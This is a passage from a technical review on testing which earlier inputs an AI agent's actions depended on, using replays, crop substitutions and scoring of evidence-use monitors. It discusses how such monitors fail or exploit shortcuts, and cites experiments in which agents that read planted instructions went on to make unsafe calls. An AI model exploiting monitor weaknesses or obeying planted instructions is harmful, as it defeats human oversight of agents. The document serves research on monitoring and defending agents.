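The correlation could be close to zero because the measurements are poor, since random error in either one pulls a correlation toward zero. The model that read documents alone had an average F1 of 0.017 with a document and 0.012 without one, so it nearly always failed either way. Only 7.5 percent of the documents contained the answer. The search programs' rankings don't have this weakness, and they also had almost no correlation with the deletion score (−0.016). But noise in the deletion score would affect both comparisons.

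The bridge group's share also rises with the length of the run, from 22.3 percent at two turns to 40.2 percent at three and 41.6 percent at four. However, length is measured after the deletion, and a longer run after the deletion raises the score by definition. Between the shortest and longest groups, the turns part of the score rises by 0.231 and the whole score by only 0.159, so the turns part more than accounts for the trend. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues therefore draw no conclusion from the trend about whether harder questions depend more on bridge documents.

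It is also unclear which runs they kept. They report dropping runs that finished in a single turn, but some recorded runs in the data must have had only one turn, because some deletions added three turns and the maximum is four. No run in the data has one turn after a deletion. If they filtered by the run's length after the deletion instead of its recorded length, they removed deletions that shortened a run to one turn and kept those that lengthened a one-turn run, which would raise the scores.

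### What the missing control means

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues compare the result of every deletion with the single recorded run, and report no replays in which nothing was changed. They set the temperature to zero and kept the hardware the same. They acknowledge that the agent may still vary, but expect the variation to have little influence on results from tens of thousands of observations.

That is reasonable for an average, where chance increases and decreases cancel. But the 35.7 percent is a count of increases only, so decreases don't offset them. Suppose no document had any effect, but 40 percent of replays scored differently from the recorded run by chance, half higher and half lower. Then 20 percent of the documents would score above 1.4, and 19 percent of all documents would count as bridge evidence. Chance alone could produce the full 35.7 percent only if about 74 percent of replays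 scored differently.

Nobody has measured that rate for this agent, and similar agents differ widely. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran agents five times at temperature zero on each of 20 HotpotQA questions. Llama 3.1 70B produced an average of 2.3 different action sequences per question and GPT-5 produced 1.4, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro repeated the same sequence every time. In *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not*, Prejzner (2026) gave small tool-using agents pairs of identical prompts at temperature zero. The outputs matched exactly in 100 of 180 pairs, and in 28 of 60 for a 7-billion-parameter model. Prejzner later repeated 80 other runs and all of them matched exactly, so the differences may depend on where in a long job the software processes a prompt. A recorded run and its deletions would normally come at different places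 in the job.

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested the same model as *Bridge Evidence*. At temperature zero, with 16-bit numbers in the common BF16 format, the length of the model's answers to mathematics problems varied with the graphics chips and batch size used. The average standard deviation was about 53 tokens. With 32-bit numbers, the length didn't change. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues don't report their number format or batch size. Chance probably explains part of the 35.7 percent, but their data can't show how much.

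The averages are another reason for caution. On average, deleting a document improved the answer's F1 by 0.02 and the next query's score by 0.05, and added 0.13 turns. The average composite score is 1.391, slightly below the zero point of 1.4, so the deletions that improved a run slightly outweighed those that harmed one. The share of documents that scored below 1.4 is missing. If it is close to 37 percent, deleting a document helped about as often as it hurt, and a score above 1.4 is weak evidence that the agent needed that document. The lower right group in the table includes both documents that had no effect and documents that made the run worse, although the researchers call the whole group "genuinely useless".

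The large number of observations protects against chance less than it seems to, because all the documents from one question, about 25 on average, share one recorded run. If the agent happened to do unusually well in that run, most of the deletions for that question will look harmful.

Unchanged replays would have added only about one run for every ten deletions, because one replay from each search could serve as the control for all ten documents the search returned. A second control could present the same documents in a different order. That would show how often this agent changes its later actions after any small edit to its prompt, even one that removes no information.

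### The example and the proposed mechanism

In the example described earlier, a passage naming Hawaii's sixth governor, Linda Lingle, helps the agent only by giving it a name to search for. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues don't report the measured effect of deleting that passage, but they mention elsewhere that the agent also read, at step 1, that Lingle was the first Republican governor of Hawaii since 1962. If both passages came from the same search, deleting the first would leave her name and party in the second, and the answer might not change.

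The example reflects the researchers' general explanation that bridge documents supply names for the agent's next query. To test this, they counted how often 227,139 names from the agent's documents appeared in its next query. Names concentrated in the supporting articles appeared 6.1 percent of the time, compared with 1.5 percent for names found only in other documents. However, they deleted nothing in this test. A name that matters to the supporting articles may already be in the question, in which case the agent could have searched for it without reading the document. The researchers don't mention excluding such names.

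The explanation also does not distinguish the bridge group. Names in bridge documents appeared in the next query 3.2 percent of the time, compared with 4.5 percent for names in the "useless" documents. The researchers used a cutoff of 1.6 instead of 1.4 for this comparison, so the groups differ somewhat from those in the table.

### Replacing images at three levels

Wang and colleagues studied six open models that can zoom in on parts of a picture: DeepEyes, Pixel Reasoner, Mini-o3, Thyme and two sizes of Qwen3-VL. They used five sets of questions about small visual details, ranging from 191 questions (V*) to 1,919.

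At the policy level, they compared each model with and without the zoom tool. The tool changed accuracy by −3.7 to +21.3 percentage points, depending on the model and question set. This comparison measures the value of having the tool but doesn't test whether an answer depended on any particular image.

The trajectory-level test is the free run described earlier, in which every crop was replaced with a random one. This cut accuracy on V* by more than 60 points for Mini-o3 and Qwen3-VL-8B but barely changed it for DeepEyes and Thyme. Thyme used the tool only about once in ten questions, so there was little to replace. DeepEyes zoomed in about once per question, so its result is better evidence that the crops didn't matter.

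The size of the loss depends on the replacement and on whether the model must answer when it reaches the tool-call limit. Qwen3-VL-8B lost 60.7 points with random crops and 29.3 with black images, while Mini-o3 lost 64.2 and 74.2. When Wang and colleagues made the models answer at the limit, the loss with random crops shrank to 18.1 points for Qwen3-VL-8B and 51.2 for Mini-o3. Most of Qwen3-VL-8B's original loss therefore came from runs that never produced an answer.

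Wang and colleagues also repeated the random-crop test with different random seeds. Mini-o3's accuracy stayed between 22.5 and 24.6 percent, compared with 87.8 percent with genuine crops. Qwen3-VL-8B's stayed between 28.8 and 36.1 percent, compared with 91.1 percent, so chance can't explain the drops in either model. The repeats show that random crops lowered overall accuracy on the question set, but not which individual answers depended on a crop.

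### The step-level formula

The step-level test is the next-decision test described earlier, which replaces a single crop. Wang and colleagues inserted the marker that opens an answer and read the model's probabilities for the answer options. Their basic measure is the gap

g = P(correct option) − P(strongest wrong option)

They calculated the gap before the call, after the real crop and after a random crop, averaging over three random crops. The effect of the crop's content is

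(g_real − g_before) − (g_random − g_before) = g_real − g_random

For example, suppose the gap is 0.10 before the call, 0.60 after the real crop and 0.25 after a random one. The gap rose by 0.50, but 0.15 of that would have happened with an irrelevant crop, so the content contributed 0.35. These are the averages on V*:

| Model | Change after the real crop | Change after a random crop | Effect of the content | Calls with an effect larger than 0.1 in either direction |
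|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 0.412 | 0.359 | 0.053 | 13% |
| Mini-o3 | 0.113 | 0.051 | 0.063 | 34% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.200 | 0.001 | 0.198 | 29% |

The results for DeepEyes show why the random crop is necessary. The model's preference for the correct answer rose sharply after a zoom, but it rose almost as much when the crop was irrelevant. Comparing only the model's preference before and after the zoom would have made the crop's effect look nearly eight times as large.

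The comparison holds fixed the text before the call, the call and its coordinates, the shape of the returned image, the picture it comes from and the answer marker. But the region the model receives no longer matches the one it requested, so part of the effect may be a reaction to the mismatch. A random crop may also include the object in question. And the model still has the full picture and any earlier crops, which may contain the same information.

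Ordinary variation matters much less here than in *Bridge Evidence*, because Wang and colleagues read the probabilities directly instead of comparing two sampled runs. When they repeated the entire analysis with four seeds, the average effect was 0.063 for Mini-o3 (standard deviation 0.004) and 0.194 for Qwen3-VL-8B (standard deviation 0.018).

The averages combine very different calls. For 64 percent of Qwen3-VL-8B's calls, the gap was already above 0.95 before the call, and the crop had almost no effect. For the remaining calls, the average effect was 0.55. The average effect was 0.28 in runs that ended with a correct answer and −0.20 in runs that ended with a wrong one, where the real crop pushed the model away from the correct option. Both effects are signs that the model depended on the crop, but they partly cancel in the overall average.

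This causes a problem when Wang and colleagues classify whole runs. They put a run in the class "Calling Without Looking", where the images supposedly have no effect on the answer, if the gap was above 0.95 before the first call or if the highest effect of any crop was below 0.01. But a strongly negative effect is also below 0.01. In the runs that Qwen3-VL-8B got wrong, the highest effect in each run averaged −0.43, so under this rule the model would be classed as ignoring images that in fact misled it. These runs hardly change the size of the class, because the model got only about 9 percent of V* questions wrong, but they are the runs that someone investigating a failure would look at.

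They also find that most of the accuracy gained from the tool comes from runs they call "Calibrated". For Qwen3-VL-8B, these runs add 7.6 points, while the net gain across all runs is 6.9 points. This result follows partly from the definition, because a run can count as Calibrated only if at least one crop moved the model toward the correct answer.

### What labels for individual actions would require

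*Bridge Evidence* would first need to compare the actions themselves. Two different queries can have the same retrieval score, so an effect of zero doesn't show that the next query stayed the same. For the Hawaii question, it might count how often the next query contains Lingle's name. The software presumably already has the queries, so this step needs no new runs.

Most of the computation would come from repeating runs. Ten continuations for each of the 23,322 deletions would take 233,220 runs, plus at least 23,000 unchanged replays if each search gets ten. Testing a random sample of the documents would be more realistic.

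The researchers would also have to decide whether a deleted document can reappear later in the run. Their software never shows the agent the same document twice, so a replay must restore the list of documents already shown. If a deleted document isn't on that list, the next search may return it, and the agent will have missed it for only one turn. The published data may contain a related problem, because the 23,322 observations cover only 16,841 different pairs of question and document.

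Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that studies like this one report how well an unedited, restored run agrees with the original. A claim about one particular path needs exact agreement, while a claim about how often the agent acts in some way needs only similar rates, within a margin chosen beforehand. Labels based on ten replays of each kind would need similar rates within such a margin.

*The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* comes closer to providing a label because it already compares each call with a suitable control. But it forces the model to answer immediately, when the model might have zoomed in again. To label the next action, the experimenter would let the model choose freely several times after the real crop and several times after the random one, and count how often it answers, zooms again or selects a particular region. To label later actions, the experimenter would continue those runs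 with only that crop changed.

The measure would have to change too, because it compares only the correct option with its strongest rival. Suppose A is correct, and the model gives options A, B and C probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 after the real crop, but 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7 after a random crop. A's probability minus its strongest rival's is −0.5 both times, so the measured effect is zero, even though the model's preferred answer changed from B to C. Comparing the probabilities of all the options would reveal the dependence without requiring the correct answer.

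Better replacement images are available. V* marks where each object is, and *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (2026) describes a test that returned either a crop centred on the object or a random, grey or black crop. A judge then checked the model's next response for one specific statement, a claim that the object was visible. *Counterfactual Sensitivity Is Not Repairability* (2026) adds a useful control for video. One version of each image keeps the content but regenerates the pixels, which shows whether processing an image is enough to change the answer. Another version scrambles the visual structure.

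The random crop has no ready equivalent for most other tools. *When Should a VLM Look?* (2026), which uses the same comparison to train models, limits its method to cropping for this reason. A random part of the same picture can naturally replace a crop, but a random part of a shipping record would look like a fault. For text outputs, the experimenter still has to write a plausible alternative for each case.

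## Scoring a monitor against the results

An evidence-use monitor is a method that identifies which earlier inputs an agent relied on for an action. It may be a language model that reads the run and picks a source, or a probe, which is a small classifier applied to the agent model's internal activations. Most monitors need far less computation than replays, so a developer could run one on every refund. The developer can check how often the monitor is right by comparing its answers with dependence labels from a sample of runs.

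### Matching the question to the labels

A monitor may rank the outputs, score each one, or answer yes or no. The experimenter should choose which of these to test before comparing the monitor with the results, because they mean different things. A ranking that puts the shipping record first doesn't show that the refund depended on it, since some output has to come first even if none had any effect.

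The monitor's answer and the label must also be about the same output and the same part of the action. An agent that cancels a flight may have decided to cancel because of a policy page, but copied the booking number from the customer's message. In *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,396 questions that each ask about one such part. In one test, they kept the run and the action the same but asked their method about a different part, which had a different source. The method then ranked the original source lower, as it should. If a monitor gives the same ranking for both questions, its top choice must be wrong for at least one of them.

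A monitor can score poorly because it defines the decisive step differently from the labels. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, asked the model Mistral-Small-24B to find the decisive step in failed customer-service runs. In many of these runs the agent had given up, and the labels marked the point where it did so. When the researchers explained this rule to the model, its accuracy rose from 0.41 to 0.85 on one set of runs and from 0.05 to 0.31 on another.

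### What the monitor may read

The monitor should get the original trajectory and nothing from the replays. If it is meant for live use, it should get only the part of the trajectory up to the action, because later steps can reveal the answer. For example, an e-mail sent after a refund may include the words "because your parcel was 8 days late", which would make it easy to guess what the refund depended on.

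The list of questions can give away the answers. If the experimenter asks only about outputs that the replays found to matter, a monitor that always answers yes will be right every time. It's better to ask about every pair of output and later action that the replays tested, in random order. The monitor's version, prompt and threshold should be final before anyone compares its answers with the replay results.

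### Metrics for one refund

In the original refund run, the $20 amount depends on all three pages the agent opens before paying. A monitor that picked one of them at random would always be right, so this run can't test a monitor. Suppose instead that the agent reads six pages, in the order below, and the experimenter runs 20 unchanged replays, plus 20 for each page with only that page changed. All the figures are invented. A page's effect is how much changing it lowers the share of replays with a $20 refund.

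| Page | Effect | Label | Monitor's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order record | 0.95 | Dependent | 0.40 |
| Customer's account page | 0.00 | Not shown to be dependent | 0.10 |
| Expired refund policy | 0.05 | Not shown to be dependent | 0.70 |
| Current refund policy | 0.90 | Dependent | 0.90 |
| Shipping record | 0.85 | Dependent | 0.80 |
| Payment help page | 0.00 | Not shown to be dependent | 0.20 |

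**Precision and recall** apply to yes-or-no answers. Precision is the share of the flagged pages that have the label "dependent", and recall is the share of the dependent pages that the monitor flags. If the monitor gives scores, both measures vary with the threshold for a yes:

| Threshold | Pages flagged | Correct | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 0.50 | 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
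| 0.30 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

The monitor's threshold should come from other runs, because picking the best one after looking at this table would make the monitor look better than it is.

**The area under the ROC curve**, or AUROC, needs no threshold. Here it comes from nine comparisons between a dependent page and a page without an effect:

| | Expired policy (0.70) | Payment help page (0.20) | Account page (0.10) |
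|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy (0.90) | Higher | Higher | Higher |
| Shipping record (0.80) | Higher | Higher | Higher |
| Order record (0.40) | Lower | Higher | Higher |

The monitor gets eight of the nine right, so its AUROC is 0.89.

A monitor can have a high AUROC but low precision when true cases are rare. Naagarajan and Streif show this for their own monitor, which detects failed runs. With its threshold set to flag 10 percent of successful runs, its precision would be 0.25 if 5 percent of runs failed and 0.06 if 1 percent did. If the experimenter has chosen runs in which dependence is common, precision will be higher on those runs than in ordinary use.

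**The rank of the first true source** suits a monitor that gives an investigator a list to work through. Its reciprocal, averaged over actions, is the mean reciprocal rank:

| Action | Monitor's top three | First true source | Reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds $20 | Current policy, shipping record, expired policy | 1st | 1.00 |
| Announces $20 in the e-mail | Account page, expired policy, shipping record | 3rd | 0.33 |

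The mean is 0.67. This measure ignores every true source after the first, so the score would be the same if the monitor ranked the order record last. Mean average precision counts every true source. For the refund, the true sources rank 1st, 2nd and 4th, and the precision at those ranks is 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4, which averages 0.92.

The choice of measure can decide which method looks better. With one small model, Liu and colleagues' method ranked the annotated source first in 38 percent of cases, compared with 45 percent for a method that removes one input at a time. But their method ranked the source in the top five in 84 percent of cases, compared with 68 percent for the removal method. Their method is therefore better for an investigator who will read five pages, while the removal method is better for a program that acts on a single answer.

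**Calibration** matters if the monitor's score is supposed to predict the size of the effect. The experimenter groups many pairs by score and compares the averages. These figures are for 100 pairs from several refund tasks:

| Scores | Pairs | Average score | Average measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.33 | 60 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.33 to 0.67 | 25 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Above 0.67 | 15 | 0.85 | 0.60 |

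Higher scores go with larger effects, but the scores are too high in every group, by 0.15 on average across all the pairs. The measured effects should keep their plus or minus signs because, without them, an output with no effect would still show an average difference of about 0.10, given ten replays of each kind and a true refund rate of 90 percent.

*TRACER*, which studies how much of each tool's output an agent should keep in its context, includes a test of this kind. It restored saved states and replayed each one with the agent's chosen settings and again with a single tool's output kept in full, using the same three random seeds for both. The predicted and measured changes in the cost of the rest of the run had a rank correlation of 0.66, and they had the same sign in 84 percent of cases. Neither figure shows whether the predictions were the right size, because doubling every prediction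 would leave both figures unchanged.

### Simple rules to compare it with

A monitor's score means little until one knows how well a rule that involves no understanding would do. On the six-page run, the obvious rules all fail:

| Rule | Page it picks |
|---|---|
| Latest output | Payment help page |
| Longest output | Account page |
| Most words in common with the refund request | Expired policy |

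On real runs, a monitor can often identify an action's main source by always picking the item immediately before the action. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, used a language model, with human review, to annotate the main source of 1,351 agent actions. In two of their six groups of runs, the median source was the item immediately before the action, so always picking that item would be right at least half the time. In the other four, the median source was two or three items back.

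Word overlap is a strong rule too. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, found that BM25, a standard formula that scores texts by the words they share, matched the best open language model they tested at finding the passage that supports a claim. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for tracing a model's outputs to its training data, was partly a response to earlier tests in which BM25 did well because the correct sources repeated the wording of the facts. In the refund run, the order record has a price of $40 and the action has an amount of $20, so the two share little wording even though the action depends almost entirely on the record. Cases like this are worth reporting separately.

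The most demanding control is a classifier trained only on the visible text. Sinha trained one on word counts and compared it with a probe, which reads the model's internal activity. Both had to predict whether an agent that had read a planted instruction, for example in a calendar entry, would go on to make an unsafe call. The word-count classifier had an AUROC of 0.855 and the probe 0.853, so the test gave no sign that reading internal activity helped. A cruder text classifier reached only 0.793, and if it had been the only control, the probe would have seemed better.

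Naagarajan and Streif pick the best positional rule on a random half of the runs and measure its accuracy on the other half, so that they can't choose whichever rule suits the argument. They repeat this over many random splits, then subtract the rule's average accuracy from the monitor's. If a monitor is right 70 percent of the time and the best rule 60 percent, the gain is 10 points, and it needs a confidence interval.

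### The last-step shortcut

Naagarajan and Streif developed this correction for a related problem, finding the step where a failed run went wrong. On three sets of airline and retail tasks, a rule that always picks the last step was right 67, 88 and 96 percent of the time. This rule beat every method they tried on those sets, including GPT-4o.

The rule does well there because of how the labels were made. In most of these failures, the agent stopped while success was still possible. No action had ruined the task, so the labels default to the point where the agent gave up, which is nearly always at the end. The range of 67 to 96 percent comes only from these three sets, though Canale and Soulis cite it as a finding about existing benchmarks in general. On the hand-written part of Who&When, a widely used benchmark with human labels, the same rule was right 12 percent of the time.

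To find out which failures had a real decisive step, Naagarajan and Streif checked after each action whether the correct remaining actions could still complete the task. The answer changed from yes to no in only 66 of 596 failures (11.1 percent). They then scored the positional rules on 38 failures with a confirmed step. The best rule was right 44.2 percent of the time, compared with 42.5 percent for random guessing. The positional rules therefore no longer worked as a shortcut, although 38 cases are too few to rank other methods.

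When Canale and Soulis forced GPT-6.1 Sol to repair each failed run by replacing its last action, its score dropped from 45.2 to 28.1 points. They also ranked the 13 models by how often each chose the step that the other models chose most. That ranking had a correlation of only 0.43 with the ranking by successful repairs, so checking a model's choice against a plausible label is a poor substitute for replaying the run.

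Dependence labels could have a similar flaw. If an experimenter tests mainly the outputs just before each payment, because those replays are the shortest, most of the "dependent" labels will be on recent outputs, and a monitor that favours recent outputs will seem more accurate than it is.

### Hard negatives and separate tasks

The expired policy in the six-page run is a hard negative, meaning an output that the agent read and that looks relevant but had no effect on its later actions. Without such cases, a monitor can score well just by detecting which outputs the agent read.

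This happened to Sinha's first probe, which was trained to separate unsafe runs from all other runs, including runs with no attack. It flagged all 141 unsafe runs before the unsafe call, but also all 99 runs in which the agent read the planted instruction and ignored it. The probe could tell attacked runs from clean ones perfectly, but among attacked runs its AUROC for predicting the unsafe call was 0.672. The better probe described above was trained only on attacked runs.

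Replays are a good source of hard negatives because they can confirm that a relevant-looking output had little effect. The experimenter can try to match each dependent output with one labeled "not shown to be dependent" that has a similar length, position and word overlap, then report the monitor's results on these pairs. Outputs that seemed to have no effect only because another source held the same fact don't belong among the hard negatives.

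If the monitor is trained at all, every run of a given task should go into the same set, either training or test. Otherwise the monitor can learn that refunds in the task about the late parcel depend on the shipping record, and give that answer regardless of what happened in the run. When Sinha split the data this way, the AUROC fell from 0.853 to 0.795 for the probe and from 0.855 to 0.780 for the word counts. Liu and colleagues chose their method's settings on 100 questions and tested it on 1,041 questions about different runs, but runs of the same task could still appear in both sets.

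A monitor can also use the agent's identity to guess whether a run will fail. In one part of Canale and Soulis's study, models watched runs and could step in to prevent a failure. Three weaker agents produced every failing run, while a stronger one produced 18 of the 25 successful runs, so a model might have recognized the stronger agent's style and left its runs alone. To check, the researchers added more successful runs by the weaker agents. The models wrongly stepped in on 8 percent of the weaker agents' successes and 18 percent of the stronger agent's, the opposite of what that shortcut would produce.

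### How label errors limit a perfect monitor

Suppose that 300 of 1,000 pairs are truly dependent. The labels catch 90 percent of these (their sensitivity) and correctly clear 95 percent of the rest (their specificity):

| | Label: dependent | Label: not dependent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly dependent | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| Truly not dependent | 35 | 665 | 700 |

A perfect monitor flags exactly the 300 dependent pairs. Of these, 270 are labeled "dependent", so its measured precision is 270/300 = 0.90. In total, 305 pairs are labeled "dependent", so its measured recall is 270/305 = 0.885. A monitor that scores 0.88 on both may therefore be close to perfect, and a difference of a few points between two good monitors may be due only to errors in the labels.

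The limit on recall gets much lower when dependence is rare, because more of the pairs labeled dependent are then false positives. If 5 percent of pairs are dependent, a perfect monitor has a recall of 0.49 when scored against the same labels. Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, simulated the same problem for medical scans. In one case, 10 percent of patients had the disease, and the labels were correct for all of them but wrong for 10 percent of healthy patients. A perfect diagnostic model then had a measured sensitivity, the medical term for recall, of about 53 percent.

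If the labels' error rates are known, it's possible to correct for them. Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, compared two correction methods, and the better one estimates recall as

(F × specificity − D) / (L − N × (1 − specificity))

Here N is the number of pairs, F the number the monitor flags, D the number of those with the label "not dependent", and L the number with the label "dependent". For the perfect monitor, this gives (300 × 0.95 − 30) / (305 − 50) = 1.

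In simulations, the method was accurate when the monitor's errors were independent of the labels' errors. It could produce impossible values, such as a recall above 1, when fewer than 10 percent or more than 90 percent of cases were positive. The method also requires estimates of error rates. Agents with planted dependencies can supply these, but the estimates may be too optimistic for ordinary runs.

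If a model judges whether two actions match, its mistakes become label errors. Goo and colleagues had five automatic checkers examine the same set of answers, and the share of citations flagged as unsupported ranged from about 3 to about 18 percent. Because the choice of judge can matter this much, a report on a monitor should name the judge behind its labels.

### Undetermined and redundant cases

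Pairs with the label "undetermined" have no right answer, so they shouldn't count for or against the monitor in the main score. Leaving them out without comment would be misleading, though, because they include many of the medium-sized effects that are hardest to detect. It helps to report how far they could change the result. Suppose a monitor gives these answers on 100 pairs:

| Label | Pairs | Flagged |
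|---|---|---|
| Dependent | 20 | 18 |
| Not shown to be dependent | 60 | 6 |
| Undetermined | 20 | 10 |

Without the undetermined pairs, precision is 18/24 = 0.75 and recall is 18/20 = 0.90. If none of the ten flagged undetermined pairs were dependent, precision would be 18/34 = 0.53, and if all of them were, it would be 28/34 = 0.82. Recall could range from 0.60 to 0.93. If another monitor has a precision of 0.80, we can't tell from these data which monitor has the higher precision. Replaying the undetermined pairs more times would help more than collecting more runs.

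Sources that give the agent the same information should be labeled together. Suppose the customer's message and the shipping record both give the delay as 8 days, and only changing both stops the refund. The experimenter can then treat the two as one source and count a monitor as correct if it names either. Scoring them separately would count a correct answer as a false alarm, because changing either output alone has no clear effect. A stricter test would require the monitor to name both. Neither test can measure whether a monitor identified the copy the agent used in the recorded run, since the replays don't show which one that was.

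### Monitors that remove inputs themselves

Some monitors delete one input at a time and measure how much this lowers the probability that the model takes the recorded action. Chen and colleagues use this leave-one-out method as a baseline. The method is close to a small replay test, which makes it a sensible monitor but complicates the scoring.

If the monitor and the labels both rely on changing one output at a time, they will miss the same redundant sources, and both may mistake a reaction to a gap for dependence. In the example with 1,000 pairs, a monitor that made exactly the same mistakes as the labels would have a precision and recall of 1.00. A perfect monitor would seem worse, with a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.885.

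*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that an imperfect reference can make a medical test look better or worse than it is, depending on whether the test and the reference err on the same patients. In the simulations for *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, the difference between two tests was strongly biased only when one test's errors were closely correlated with the reference's and the other's were not. Comparing a leave-one-out monitor with one that only reads the transcript creates that situation. The correction for label errors doesn't help, because it assumes independent errors.

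A fairer comparison uses labels from a different kind of change than the monitor makes. If the monitor deletes inputs, the experimenter can produce the labels by replacing inputs with plausible false values, changing both sources together when two hold the same fact. The experimenter can also compare the monitors on agents with planted dependencies, where the right answers don't come from replays.

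### Using the labels for another model

A dependence label describes one model with one prompt. Another model may follow the policy from memory, trust the customer more than the shipping system, or refund everyone who complains. In Naagarajan and Streif's replay test, the share of failures with a confirmed decisive step was 35.3 percent for one agent and zero for another on the same airline tasks.

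Replay results can also depend on what the model learned in training. A page of general shipping law may have no effect on a model that has already learned the law, but a large effect on one that hasn't. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) reports a similar problem with four methods that estimate how much each part of a prompt contributed to a response. Their scores became unreliable when the model had already learned the same content in training.

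Monitors also may not carry over from one model to another. Sinha trained the same kind of probe on the same mixture of unsafe and other runs for three models. For Qwen, the probe mainly detected whether the agent had read an attack. For OLMo, it detected both the attack and the upcoming unsafe call. For Mistral, it predicted the unsafe call but tended to rank runs where the agent ignored an attack below clean runs.

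Liu and colleagues report more encouraging results. Their method uses small models to analyse a larger model's actions, and it ranked the annotated sources well even when the small models would often have acted differently. But people and a language model had annotated those sources by reading the runs, so the result shows that one model can help find the visible basis for another's action, not that the two models depend on the same outputs.

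After a change of model or prompt, the experimenter should replay a random sample of the old pairs with the new agent. The new agent has to run the same tasks from the beginning first, because it may take a different route from the original trajectories. If 50 pairs occur in both sets of runs and 15 get a different label, roughly 30 percent of the old labels are wrong for the new agent, which is too many to tell a good monitor from a mediocre one.

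## How existing monitors have been tested

Most published tests of evidence-use monitors compare a monitor's answers with sources that people or language models picked by reading the run, with the design of a test scenario, or with what the agent did next. These tests don't use replays. A monitor can score well on any of them and still be wrong about which outputs an action depended on.

### Re-scoring a fixed action

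A common approach is to keep the recorded action word for word, change the history before it, and have a model calculate how probable the action would then be. The agent doesn't act again, so it has no chance to retry a lookup or do something else instead. Three methods work this way:

- Leave-one-out, described earlier, deletes one input at a time from the full history.
- Incremental scoring adds the inputs in their original order and measures how far the probability rises as each one arrives.
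- ContextCite, also described earlier, fits a formula to the results of many random deletions. The formula's weights are the scores.

The methods can disagree sharply about redundant sources. Suppose the customer's message and the shipping record both give the delay as 8 days. A model gives the $20 refund a probability of 0.90 with both in the history, 0.80 with only the record, 0.70 with only the message and 0.05 with neither. The scores below are in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), to put all three methods on the same scale:

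| Method | Customer's message | Shipping record |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.81 | 1.35 |
| Incremental scoring | 3.79 | 1.35 |
| ContextCite | 2.30 | 2.84 |

Removing both sources lowers the log odds by 5.14, but the leave-one-out scores add up to only 2.16 because each source can replace the other. Incremental scoring attributes most of the effect to the message only because the message came first. ContextCite's weights add up to the full 5.14 if all four combinations of the two sources are tested equally often, and with two inputs they equal the Shapley shares.

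Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, use incremental scoring to find the most influential steps of a run, then score the sentences in those steps. A sentence's score is the sum of two terms. The first is how much the action's log probability falls when the sentence is deleted. The second is the action's log probability given that sentence alone, minus its log probability given the whole history up to that step. A sentence therefore ranks high if the action becomes much less likely without it, if it is nearly enough to produce the action alone, or both.

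Qian and colleagues tested their method on eight runs they had constructed, with Llama-3.1-70B as both the agent and the scoring model. In one run, an agent told to be extremely frugal recommended a $1,000 office chair. The highest-scoring step was a message from the user saying that an expensive laptop had helped them earn $800. That is a believable explanation, and a replay could check it by changing the message so that the laptop earned nothing. They call their first stage "incremental replay", but it only re-scores the recorded action.

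To create the reference answers, five people marked the sentences they thought had most likely contributed to the action. Only sentences that all five marked counted as correct, and these were probably the obvious ones. The top-ranked sentence was correct in 93.75 percent of cases, compared with 81.25 percent for both leave-one-out and ContextCite. Those figures equal 15/16 and 13/16, so the difference is probably two cases out of 16. The test also covered only sentences inside the steps that incremental scoring had selected, so it can't show whether those were the right steps.

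### A larger test of two of these methods

The benchmark of 1,351 annotated runs by Chen and colleagues includes results for leave-one-out and incremental scoring. This is how often each method ranked the annotated main source first, in the 1,349 runs that they scored:

| What the agent did | Runs | Leave-one-out | Incremental scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked on the user's task | 409 | 37.2% | 62.1% |
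| Took an unsafe action | 531 | 54.1% | 34.1% |
| Refused an unsafe request | 409 | 69.7% | 15.4% |
| All | 1,349 | 53.7% | 36.9% |

The main source came immediately before the action in 511 of these runs, so a rule that always picks the preceding item would be right 37.9 percent of the time, slightly more often than incremental scoring. Leave-one-out was more accurate than that rule overall, but its accuracy fell from about 92 percent when the source came immediately before the action to about 30 percent when it came earlier. Its accuracy was lowest, at 12.0 percent, for actions on the user's task whose main source came earlier.

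Part of that failure may come from a mismatch between the method and the labels. The labels are supposed to mark the root cause of the action, which for an ordinary task is often the user's original request. Leave-one-out deletes the request but keeps everything the agent did because of it. If the agent has already opened the order, policy and shipping pages, the refund may still look probable without the customer's complaint. So leave-one-out estimates the request's direct effect, while the label is closer to its total effect. A replay that changed the complaint at the start and let the agent run freely could show a large effect.

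Chen and colleagues also annotated the intermediate steps of unsafe actions, with similar results. They distinguish an attack chain, through which an attacker's influence spreads, from an execution chain, through which the agent carries out the unsafe action. In runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents that read planted instructions, the three items leave-one-out ranked highest included 80.4 percent of the execution steps but only 23.3 percent of the attack steps.

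The reference labels here also come from annotation, much of it done by language models. A model drafted the labels, a program checked their order, and a model acting as reviewer checked their meaning. Labels that failed went back to a model for repair. Chen and colleagues also report human review, and acknowledge that some runs may have other plausible explanations. If an agent read a planted instruction but continued with the user's task, the annotation treats the instruction as a distractor. Nobody replayed those runs without the instruction to see whether it had changed anything.

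### The gradient method of A3Bench

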